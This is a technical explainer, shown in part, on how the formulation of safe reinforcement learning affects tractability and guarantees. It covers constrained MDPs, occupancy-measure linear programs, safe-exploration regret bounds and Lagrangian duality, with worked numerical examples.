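# How the mathematical formulation of safe reinforcement learning affects its tractability and its guarantees

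## What a safe reinforcement learning problem asks for and what a guarantee covers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm within a limit. For example, a walking robot must cover ground without overloading its joints or falling over, and a program that schedules a power system must perform well without destabilising the supply. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) mentions both kinds of use.

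Researchers formalize this demand in several ways that look similar but differ in how much computation a solution takes and in what anyone can guarantee about the trained agent.

### The constrained problem

Safe reinforcement learning problems are usually built on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each new state, depend only on the current state and action. One run of the process is called an episode. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it gives a single action probability 1 in each state, and randomised otherwise. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step and ignores the earlier history.

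The standard way to total rewards over time is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Chance affects the return, so the usual score for a policy π is its expected return, R(π).

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds one or more costs whose expected totals must stay within given limits. The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Costs add up just as rewards do, which gives each policy an expected total cost C(π). With a single cost limit d, the problem is:

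maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint, and strictly feasible if every cost is strictly below its limit. Some authors reverse the sign and set a minimum for a "constraint reward" instead of a maximum for a cost, which is equivalent.

One alternative to a CMDP is to subtract the cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) discusses this option because a well-known conjecture of Richard Sutton's, on one reading, holds that a single reward function is enough for anything we might want an agent to do. The CMDP is partly a convenience, since people can often state a limit when they cannot state an exchange rate between, say, passenger comfort and collisions. But the two formulations also differ mathematically, as a very small example shows.

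### One decision, two actions

Suppose the agent makes only one decision. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on expected cost is 0.3.

A policy here is a single number p, the probability of taking the risky action. Its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best feasible policy has p = 0.3 and an expected reward of 0.3. The best policy has to randomise because the only deterministic policies are always taking the risky action, which breaks the limit, and always taking the safe action, which earns nothing.

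An unconstrained MDP never requires this. A randomised choice earns a weighted average of what the separate actions earn, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action. The limit is what breaks the argument, since it rules out the best action taken every time but permits it some of the time. (Nor does any fixed price on cost single out p = 0.3, which matters for the methods that use Lagrange multipliers.)

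In a constrained MDP, the best policy can also depend on how often the agent starts in each state, whereas an ordinary MDP has one deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the immediate reward counts. On the right, the agent gets 1 of the main reward and 1 of a second reward whose expected total must not fall below 0. On the left, it can stay and get neither reward, or move and get 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3 and gets an average main reward of 0.5, twice that of the best feasible deterministic policy. The agent must always stay if it always starts on the left, but it can always move if it starts there half the time or less, because the second reward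 from starts on the right offsets the loss from moving on the left.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* studies limits on long-run average costs in finite problems where every deterministic policy settles into one recurring set of states. It proves that K constraints never require randomising in more than K states, however many states the problem has. With one constraint, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

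Some people still prefer a deterministic policy, because a website operator or a carmaker may find it hard to explain that a random draw decided what happened to a particular customer. That preference is reasonable, but a deterministic policy takes more computation to find.

### Easy problems and hard ones

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables, where each constraint is also a limit on a weighted sum. The running example, maximising p subject to p ≤ 0.3 and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, is a linear program. Convex programs are a wider class in which the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the feasible region, and any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall.

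An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For an input of size 100, a cubic algorithm takes on the order of a million steps, while one that doubles its work with each extra item takes about 10³⁰. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for linear programs, and for convex programs under mild conditions.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a class of problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known or expected. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would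 give a fast method for all.

Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs, released by Anthropic and OpenAI on 23 November, of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no such method exists. Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP itself at 96%. NP-hardness is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no fast algorithm. It also concerns the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still do perfectly well on the instances people care about.

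A small change in how a problem is stated can determine whether it is tractable. In the lecture *Convex Optimization*, Boyd (2004) gives the example of a polyhedron described by linear inequalities. Finding the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it is easy, but finding the smallest ellipsoid that contains it is NP-hard.

The tractability of a CMDP also depends on whether policies may randomise. If they may, checking whether a feasible policy exists means solving a set of linear inequalities. The variables are occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. If policies must be deterministic, the same check is NP-hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once in a network of one-way roads.

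Each town becomes a state, and each road out of it becomes an action. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the home town, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. Starting from home, an agent following a deterministic policy either never returns or repeats a fixed loop. If the loop has m towns, the return is 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵐ), which is different for each m. An upper and a lower bound on the return can therefore force it to equal the value for a loop through all the towns. Any procedure that decides whether a feasible deterministic policy exists thus also decides whether there is a round trip that visits every town once.

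This result does not rule out approximation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time for several kinds of cost limit, including limits on expected cost.

### Four questions to put to a guarantee

The meaning of "this method satisfies the constraint" depends on which policy the claim covers, which quantity the constraint limits, when the claim holds, and what it assumes.

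Guarantees differ first in which policy they cover. Training produces a long sequence of policies, and a theorem may cover each of them, their average, or only the last one. If a run on the example produces "always risky" in 30 rounds out of 100 and "always safe" in the other 70, a mixture policy, which draws one of these at random and follows it, has an expected cost of exactly 0.3. The last iterate, or final policy, has a cost of either 0 or 1. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that the standard theory for the most common methods covers the mixture, while practitioners normally use the final policy. The software does not flag when someone substitutes one for the other.

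Then there is the quantity. A limit on expected cost permits bad episodes as long as good ones balance them. In the example, the best policy incurs a cost of 1, more than three times the limit, in 30% of episodes, and it is still feasible. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about keeping a chemical process below a maximum temperature: the CMDP "provides only statistical safety guarantees". Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common ways to write the constraint, some in terms of averages and others in terms of probabilities or certainties. One can also limit the tail through conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst given fraction of cases. The same number, 0.3, then means very different things:

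| What must hold | Highest permitted chance of the risky action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost is at most 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| At most 5% of episodes cost more than 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average cost over the worst 10% of episodes is at most 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Every episode costs at most 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A guarantee about one quantity sometimes yields a guarantee about another. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is no greater than the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A policy that keeps the expected number below 0.05 therefore has less than a 5% chance of ever entering one. The bound is conservative because it counts repeated visits within one episode separately, so enforcing it can reduce reward.

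The timing of a guarantee matters most to anyone who trains on real equipment, because an agent that meets its limit once training has converged may have broken it thousands of times on the way. For each method in their survey, Wachi and colleagues record whether it has a safety guarantee during training, after convergence, or neither. Among the methods that limit expected total cost and learn by interacting with the environment, they list only DOPE as having a guarantee during training. They list several of the best-known methods in this group, such as constrained policy optimization (CPO) and reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO), as having neither guarantee. Guarantees during training are much more common among methods that limit the cost of each step. An agent that learns from a fixed set of past data cannot break the limit during training because it takes no actions, but its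 policy still has to be safe when it is deployed.

The assumptions are the easiest part of a guarantee to overlook. A theorem may require that the transition probabilities be known, or that the policy be a table with a separate entry for each state. If an engineer replaces that table with a neural network, the theorem stops applying without any warning. Many of the earlier last-iterate guarantees that Lu and colleagues list also assume "coverage", meaning that every state has some chance of being the starting state. A robot that always starts from the same pose does not satisfy this condition. Lu and colleagues drop it in their own analysis, but when they replace the table with a simple parametric family of policies, they need the family's approximation error to shrink with the fourth power of the desired accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.1, the error must be around 0.0001, up to constants.

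### Four approaches

The oldest approach, common in operations research, assumes the transition probabilities are known and computes the whole policy at once by solving a linear or convex program.

Lagrangian and primal-dual methods turn the constraint into a penalty and alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty's weight. Practitioners favour them because they are easy to implement and, as Spoor and colleagues note, work with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

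A third group of methods, including CPO, tries to keep every policy update within the limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, lists these methods as a separate family. They appeal to researchers who worry about violations while training neural networks.

State augmentation adds a quantity, such as the remaining cost allowance, to what the policy observes, so that the agent can act more carefully as the allowance runs out. It appeals mainly to researchers who want limits that hold in every episode, or at every moment within one. McMahan's algorithm also uses a form of augmentation, and it handles limits on expected cost as well as these stricter limits.

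## Solving the whole problem as a linear or convex program

A policy's probabilities are awkward to optimise directly because they multiply. For example, the chance that a robot enters a corridor and then speeds in it is the chance that it picks the corridor times the chance that it speeds once there. Expected reward is therefore not linear in the policy, and in general not even concave, so a search through policies can get stuck at a poor solution. Operations researchers avoid this by first solving for how often the agent should take each action in each state, then recovering the policy from those frequencies.

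### The linear program

The occupancy measure μ(s, a) of a policy is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected return is Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. Both are weighted sums of the unknowns, as a linear program requires.

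Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, since an agent cannot spend time in a state without getting there. If ρ(s) is the chance of starting in s, the shares must satisfy a flow constraint for every state:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′).

The left side is the time spent in s. The right side adds the time due to starting there and the time due to moves into s from every state s′ and action a′. With K cost limits, the full program is:

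maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- the flow constraint for every state,
- Σ μ(s, a) cₖ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) dₖ for every cost k,
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The policy is each share divided by the total for its state: π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ μ(s, a′). In a state that the agent never visits, the policy can choose any action. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) notes that if μ satisfies the flow constraints, the policy extracted from it has exactly μ as its occupancy measure. The change of variables therefore loses nothing.

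The decision between a safe and a risky action has one state, and setting γ = 0 makes only the immediate outcome count. The program maximises μ(risky) subject to μ(safe) + μ(risky) = 1, μ(risky) ≤ 0.3 and μ(safe), μ(risky) ≥ 0. The solution is μ(safe) = 0.7 and μ(risky) = 0.3.

With more states, the division changes the values. In the earlier example with a left and a right state, the program assigns 0.5 to staying on the left and 0.25 to moving. Dividing both by their total, 0.75, gives the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

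### Why K limits need at most K randomised states

The feasible region of this program is a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and at least one of its corners is optimal if the program has a solution. At a corner, which optimisers call a basic solution, the number of non-zero variables is no greater than the number of independent rows. With S states and K limits there are at most S + K rows. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one non-zero share, which leaves at most K for second or third actions. (States that it never visits do not upset the count, because their flow rows are empty once one drops the variables that are zero.)

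*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same counting argument to a tail-risk objective. Its program has at most S + 2 independent rows and one extra variable that is always positive, so at most S + 1 shares are non-zero and the agent randomises in at most one state. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) counts a state where the agent randomises among three actions as two randomisations, and the argument bounds the total number of randomisations counted this way.

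A policy that randomises in only one state can still make many random draws, because the agent draws again each time it returns to that state. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that there is also an optimal policy that randomises only up to some step and then follows a fixed deterministic rule, but this policy has to keep track of time.

The count applies only to corner solutions. When several policies tie for the best, an interior-point solver may return a blend of them that randomises in many more states. The blend's reward and cost are just as good, but users who need to limit randomness can set the solver to return a basic solution, which is a corner. Finding the best policy with no randomness at all is a separate, NP-hard problem.

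### What an exact solution provides

Solving the problem as a linear program guarantees that the answer is the best over all policies. Lu and colleagues' algorithm never constructs this program, but their proof that the algorithm converges still uses occupancy measures, because the problem is concave in those variables but not in the policy.

Solving the program can also prove that a set of demands is impossible to meet. Suppose the expected reward in the running example must also be at least 0.5. The constraints now include μ(risky) ≥ 0.5 and μ(risky) ≤ 0.3, and subtracting one from the other gives 0 ≥ 0.2. Every infeasible linear program has a weighted combination of constraints that gives such a contradiction, and a solver can output the weights for anyone to check. By contrast, when a learning algorithm keeps breaking its limit, it is hard to tell whether the limit is impossible to meet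 or the training was poor.

Each limit also has a shadow price, the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed. In the running example, raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.1 to the best reward, so the shadow price is 1. Above a limit of 1 the shadow price is zero, because the limit no longer restricts the agent. The shadow prices solve a second linear program, the dual, which has one variable for each row of the original. In the example, the dual minimises v + 0.3λ subject to v ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and v + λ ≥ 1. Its solution is v = 0 and λ = 1, with a value of 0.3, the same as the best reward.

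The two values match in much more general problems. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, there is no duality gap between the two programs. The variable λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the cost limit. At λ = 1 the risky action is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the safe one, so no fixed λ singles out a probability of 0.3, but the occupancy measure does.

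### Arizona's highways

The best-known deployed case is a road maintenance system in Arizona. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes how the state computed maintenance policies for each mile of a 7,400-mile highway network. A later article, *20/30 Hindsight*, sets out the formulation. A Markov process describes how traffic and weather wear down the pavement and how much it improves at different levels of funding. A linear program minimises the transportation department's total cost, subject to the constraint that the network meets specified road quality standards.

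Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved $14 million in its first year, 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. They forecast another $101 million in savings over the following four years. Both figures are the developers' own, but the first-year saving is large for a change in how a department plans its repairs.

This method suits road maintenance unusually well. A policy that resurfaces cracked pavement with probability 0.3 can mean resurfacing 30% of the cracked miles, so nobody has to justify a random decision. A limit on an average is also reasonable when the average covers thousands of miles.

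*Probabilistic Behavior of Pavements* (Wang, Zaniewski and Way, 1994) addressed inadequacies in the original prediction model by estimating new transition probabilities from the state's performance records, and found that a Markov model then described real pavement satisfactorily. Improving the model took data from actual roads because an optimal policy doesn't show whether the probabilities used to compute it are right.

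Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006) explain in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System* that the department eventually replaced the system because it wanted software that would also support maintenance operations. They worked for the company that supplied the replacement but still describe the old approach as adequate for its original purpose.

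### When there are too many states

A robot on a 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 states, and with four possible moves in each, the linear program has 40,000 variables. A modern solver can handle that, especially because each move leads to only a few neighbouring cells, so almost all the coefficients are zero. But a machine with twenty sensors that each give one of ten readings has 10²⁰ states, and storing one eight-byte number for each state would take 800 million terabytes.

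The linear program can still be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of sensors. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) attributes the limited use of linear programming on constrained MDPs to problem size.

Continuous states make the program infinite. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that if a grid is laid over the states, the best value on the grid converges to the true best value as the grid gets finer. But dividing twenty continuous readings into ten intervals each brings back the 10²⁰ states. *Convex programming in optimal control and information theory* (Sutter, 2017) reduces the infinite program to a finite convex one in two stages and bounds the error of each. The first stage searches only among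 combinations of a limited set of functions, and the second either samples the constraints at random or uses a fast gradient method. Explicit error bounds are valuable because most ways of shrinking the program can introduce errors that go unnoticed.

*Column-Randomized Linear Programs* (2020) solves a linear program using only a random sample of its variables, with MDPs as one application. Discarding the variable μ(s, a) forbids action a in state s. Any solution of the smaller program is also feasible in the full one, so it still satisfies the constraints, though it may earn less reward. But if the smaller program has no solution, the full program may still be feasible, because the sample may have left out the safe actions. If we sample constraints instead of variables, an infeasible sample does prove that the full program is infeasible, but a solution may violate a constraint that was left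 out.

A common way to shrink the program is to enforce only a few weighted sums of the flow constraints, with weights that depend on chosen features of the states. Suppose an agent starts in a calm state, where it can stay for no reward or leave for a reward of 1. If it leaves, it enters a hazardous state permanently and incurs a cost of 1 per step there. The discount factor γ is 1/2, and the agent may spend at most 0.3 of its discounted time in the hazardous state.

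The crudest version replaces the two flow constraints with their sum, which requires only that all shares add up to 1. The best solution then assigns the entire share to leaving the calm state and none to the hazardous state, so its cost is 0. But the policy extracted from this solution is "always leave", and an agent following it spends half its discounted time in the hazardous state.

The guarantee was lost when the table of shares was normalised into a policy. Normalising turns any table of shares into a valid policy, even a table that no agent could produce, so the policy may exceed the cost limit although the solver's output lists the limit as satisfied. The remedy is to estimate the extracted policy's cost separately.

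If the program uses an estimated model, its solution can exceed the true cost limit, because an optimal solution often sits exactly on the limit and leaves no slack for error. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the risky action costs 1 but is estimated to cost 0.75. The constraint becomes 0.75 μ(risky) ≤ 0.3, and the optimal solution takes the risky action with probability 0.4. The computed cost is 0.3, but the true cost is 0.4. One response is to require the limit to hold for every model in a given range, which leads to the harder robust problem.

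### Working from a fixed dataset

Offline methods, which learn from recorded data without interacting with the environment, often approximate the program in two of these ways at once. They write it as a saddle-point problem, a game in which one player chooses μ to maximise reward and the other chooses a value function V, with one number per state, to penalise violations of the flow constraints. Because the data cover only some states and actions, these methods write μ as a weight w times the data distribution and replace the unknown transition probabilities with averages over the dataset. They also restrict w and V to limited classes of functions, such as neural networks.

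Hong and Tewari restate a result by Zhan and colleagues that the game can have a saddle point whose extracted policy is not optimal, even when the classes contain both the optimal w and the optimal V. The agent in the calm state shows how this can happen, because a restricted class may contain no V that penalises a particular breach of the flow constraints.

Repairing this takes either more data or stronger assumptions. Zhan and colleagues added a regularisation term that rules out the spurious solutions. According to Hong and Tewari, this method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples for an accuracy of ε, while *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives 1/ε⁶ for the same method. The usual rate is 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the usual rate gives 100 samples, compared with 10,000 or a million for the regularised method.

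Hong and Tewari return to 1/ε² without regularisation. They assume that the dataset covers whatever an optimal policy does, with a known bound on how thin the coverage gets, and that the class of value functions contains the value function of every stationary policy. The coverage assumption improves on some earlier methods for constrained problems, which needed data that covered every policy met during training. Hong and Tewari call the assumption on value functions "mild". It always holds when the values are stored in a table, but with a neural network it is hard to see how anyone could check it, because there are infinitely many policies and the data covers few of them.

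### Learning the model without breaking the limit

An agent that can interact with its environment can solve the program again as its estimates improve. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, do this with a simulator that returns samples for any state and action. Because some corner of the polytope is optimal, their algorithm only has to tell the best corner from the others, and the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². However, in the case without limits, their bound grows with S⁴, where S is the number of states, while the best worst-case bounds grow with S. Going by these formulas alone, with 10,000 states the new bound is smaller only when ε is below about 10⁻¹². The method also permits violations of up to ε.

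For agents that have to respect the limit while they learn, the main reference is Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Algorithms that Efroni and colleagues had analysed a year earlier let the total violation grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues reduce it to zero, provided that the agent starts with a known policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the limit d. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, repeats these steps in every episode:

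1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from past visits, with error margins that shrink as visits accumulate.
2. Raise each cost estimate by a multiple of its margin, and each reward estimate by a larger multiple.
3. If the known policy's raised cost is not yet below the midpoint between c₀ and d, run the known policy again.
4. Otherwise, solve a linear program for the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most d, and run it.

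Raising the costs rules out any policy that might break the limit. Raising the rewards steers the agent towards actions it has rarely tried, and this second increase has to be large because the raised costs can temporarily rule out even the best policy.

With a chosen high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during training has an expected cost within the limit d, though a single episode can still exceed it. This is stronger than a guarantee on their average cost alone. With n episodes of T steps, S states and A actions, the regret (the total reward lost compared with always running the best feasible policy) is of order T³√(S³An) / (d − c₀), up to logarithms and a smaller term, so the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√n.

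With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a margin d − c₀ of 1, the theory allows the algorithm to repeat the known policy for about 40 million episodes before it tries anything else, up to constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case bound, and actual runs may be much faster. Each episode also requires solving a linear program with on the order of SAT variables.

The paper's second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, avoids the linear programs. It includes the cost in the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, solves the resulting unconstrained problem by dynamic programming, and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time. It needs to know that a safe policy with cost c₀ exists, but not what that policy is. The regret has the same leading term, but the guarantee on cost is weaker. The total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but in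 that total, episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it. The bound can also be large. In the same ten-state problem with a limit of 5, the formula gives more than 200 million units of cost, ignoring constant factors, while a single episode can incur at most 10.

Later work has mostly lowered the regret. *DOPE* (2021) cut the regret bound by a factor of √S with no constraint violations. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) cut it by a further factor of √T with a variant called DOPE+, and ran both algorithms for 200,000 episodes on a problem with three states. Neither algorithm violated the constraint, and DOPE+ had lower regret.

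All these bounds get worse when the known policy is only barely safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) largely removes this weakness. It builds on a rule that randomly chooses between the known policy and a promising candidate at the start of each episode. If the known policy's cost is at most β and a cautious upper estimate of the candidate's cost is w, the rule picks the known policy with probability (w − d)/(w − β). In the running example, the safe action is the known policy and the risky one is the candidate, so this probability is (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.7.

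Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses such draws to search for a policy with a larger margin, staying within the limit throughout, and then relies on that policy in place of the initial one. If g is the initial policy's margin and G is the largest margin of any policy, the regret falls from the order of √n/g to √n/G + 1/(gG). For a million episodes with g = 0.01 and G = 0.5, it drops from 100,000 to 2,200, ignoring other factors. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors.

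*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that about SAT³/ε² episodes are enough to find a final policy within ε of the best reward if that policy may exceed the limit by up to ε. This matches the lower bound for problems with no limit. If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, the paper's algorithm needs about SAT⁵/(ε²G²) episodes, which is 100 times as many for ten-step episodes and G = 1.

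All of these guarantees during learning are for problems whose states can be listed in a table, so none applies directly to the machine with twenty sensors.

### Convex objectives and the number of episodes

Some goals can't be written as weighted sums of occupancies. An exploring agent might aim to spread its time evenly over all states, and an imitating agent might aim to keep its occupancies close to an expert's. Convex reinforcement learning handles such goals by minimizing a convex function of the occupancies under the same flow constraints. The problem is therefore still a convex program and still has the guarantee of a global optimum.

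*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2022) shows that the usual reading of that program is flawed, because an occupancy measure is an average over infinitely many episodes, while a deployed agent runs only a few. Suppose a cleaning robot should divide each day evenly between two rooms. One policy chooses a room by coin toss each morning and stays there all day, and another switches rooms every hour. Both spend half their time in each room on average, so the convex program rates them as equally good, even though the first leaves one room dirty every day.

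In general, the program optimizes the score of the average over episodes, but the average of the individual episodes' scores is what matters in deployment. The two are equal if the score is linear. If the score is concave, such as one that rewards an even spread, the score of the average is at least as high as the average score, so the program can overestimate how well the agent will perform.

Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising a policy for infinitely many episodes and then running it for only n. The loss is at most of order LT√(S/n), where L measures how sharply the score responds to a change in the occupancies. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many episodes.

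The bound is loose for small n. The scores of two occupancy measures can never differ by more than 2L, but with ten states, ten steps and 95% confidence, the full formula only drops below 2L after about 50,000 episodes. The bound therefore proves that the gap closes as n grows, but gives little information about its size for a single episode. Examples like the cleaning robot, together with a numerical study by Mutti and colleagues, are better evidence that the gap can be large. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies the same issue for problems with no fixed end.

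Ordinary CMDPs do not have this problem, because their rewards and costs are linear in the occupancies. Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where optimising for infinitely many episodes also gives the right policy for a few. They list imitation, exploration and risk-averse objectives among those where it does not. A road department can mostly ignore the difference even when its objective is nonlinear, because it averages over thousands of miles, but someone who deploys a single robot once has no such average to rely on.

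*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) offers a fix for single episodes of limited length. It lets the policy also observe a running count of how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and proves that the agent needs no other history to act optimally. The result is a standard MDP, but a large one. With ten states and four actions, there are up to 8 billion possible sets of counts after ten steps.

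## Lagrangian and primal-dual methods

A machine with twenty sensors has too many states for a linear program, but a neural network can still learn to control it by trial and error. Lagrangian methods extend this approach to constrained problems by subtracting a penalty of λ from the reward for each unit of cost. For a fixed λ, this gives an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. The method must also find the right λ, which is one number per cost limit regardless of the number of states.

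Engineers who penalise cost often choose the penalty's weight by hand. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning these weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links a weight to the trained agent's cost. If engineers constrain the cost instead, the algorithm finds the weight. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* that searching directly over policies lets engineers monitor reward and cost, use neural networks for large problems and learn from simulated episodes. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists six standard algorithms adapted to use a Lagrange multiplier.

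### The Lagrangian and its dual

For a policy π and a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The Lagrangian L(π, λ) subtracts λ from a policy's expected return for each unit of expected cost above the limit d and adds λ for each unit below it. The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. Since the term λd is the same for every policy, computing D(λ) means solving the ordinary MDP with reward r − λc.

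Every value of D is an upper bound on the best feasible reward. A feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward, and D(λ) is at least its Lagrangian. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible reward, and strong duality means the gap is zero. For a fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ. D is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex even when the original problem is not.

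In the running example, taking the risky action with probability p gives L = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ. The best p is 1 when λ is below 1, and 0 when λ is above 1, so

D(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.3λ.

This gives a bound of 1 at λ = 0, 0.65 at λ = 0.5 and 0.6 at λ = 2. The minimum is 0.3 at λ = 1, which matches the solution of the linear program's dual, so the duality gap is zero. At this λ, all policies have the same Lagrangian value.

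The zero duality gap depends on randomisation. If the agent may only use deterministic policies, the best feasible reward falls to 0, but D stays the same because the maximum over p is already reached at p = 0 or p = 1. This leaves a gap of 0.3.

### Why the gap is zero

A CMDP is not convex in the policy, so standard duality theory for convex problems does not guarantee a zero duality gap. Ding and colleagues give a small example in which even the set of feasible policies is not convex. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one policy is strictly feasible.

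Their proof looks at how the best reward changes as the limit moves. Let R*(d) be the best reward under a limit of d. A general theorem of convex analysis gives strong duality if Slater's condition holds and R* is concave. The proof that it is concave has four steps:

1. Take two limits, d₁ and d₂, and the best policy for each.
2. Average the occupancy measures of these policies. Occupancy measures form a convex set, so the average is also the occupancy measure of some policy.
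3. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. The new policy's reward is therefore the average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two limits.
4. The best reward at the average limit is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards. The same holds for any weighted average.

The second step works because averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging policies. Suppose a robot enters a corridor with probability p and, once inside, speeds with probability q. One policy has p = q = 1 and another has p = q = 0. Averaging the probabilities gives p = q = 1/2, so the robot speeds in the corridor in a quarter of episodes. If we average the occupancy measures instead, it speeds there in half of episodes, as it does under the policy with p = 1/2 and q = 1.

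In the running example, R*(d) rises linearly to 1 and then stays flat, so it is concave. If only deterministic policies are allowed, it is 0 for every limit below 1 and then jumps to 1, so it is not concave.

Altman proved strong duality through linear programming. Paternain and colleagues later stated it for continuous states and actions, but their theorem assumes the policy can use any distribution over actions in any state. A neural network can represent only some of these policies, so strong duality for neural network policies needs a separate argument.

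### How slack bounds the multiplier

An algorithm that searches for λ needs to know how far to look, and a strictly feasible policy provides a bound. Let π̄ be a policy whose cost is ξ below the limit, let λ* be the best multiplier and let R* be the best feasible reward. Because the gap is zero,

R* = D(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) = R(π̄) + λ*ξ,

and therefore λ* ≤ (R* − R(π̄))/ξ. In the running example, the safe action has a reward of 0 and a slack of 0.3, so the bound is 0.3/0.3 = 1, which is exactly λ*.

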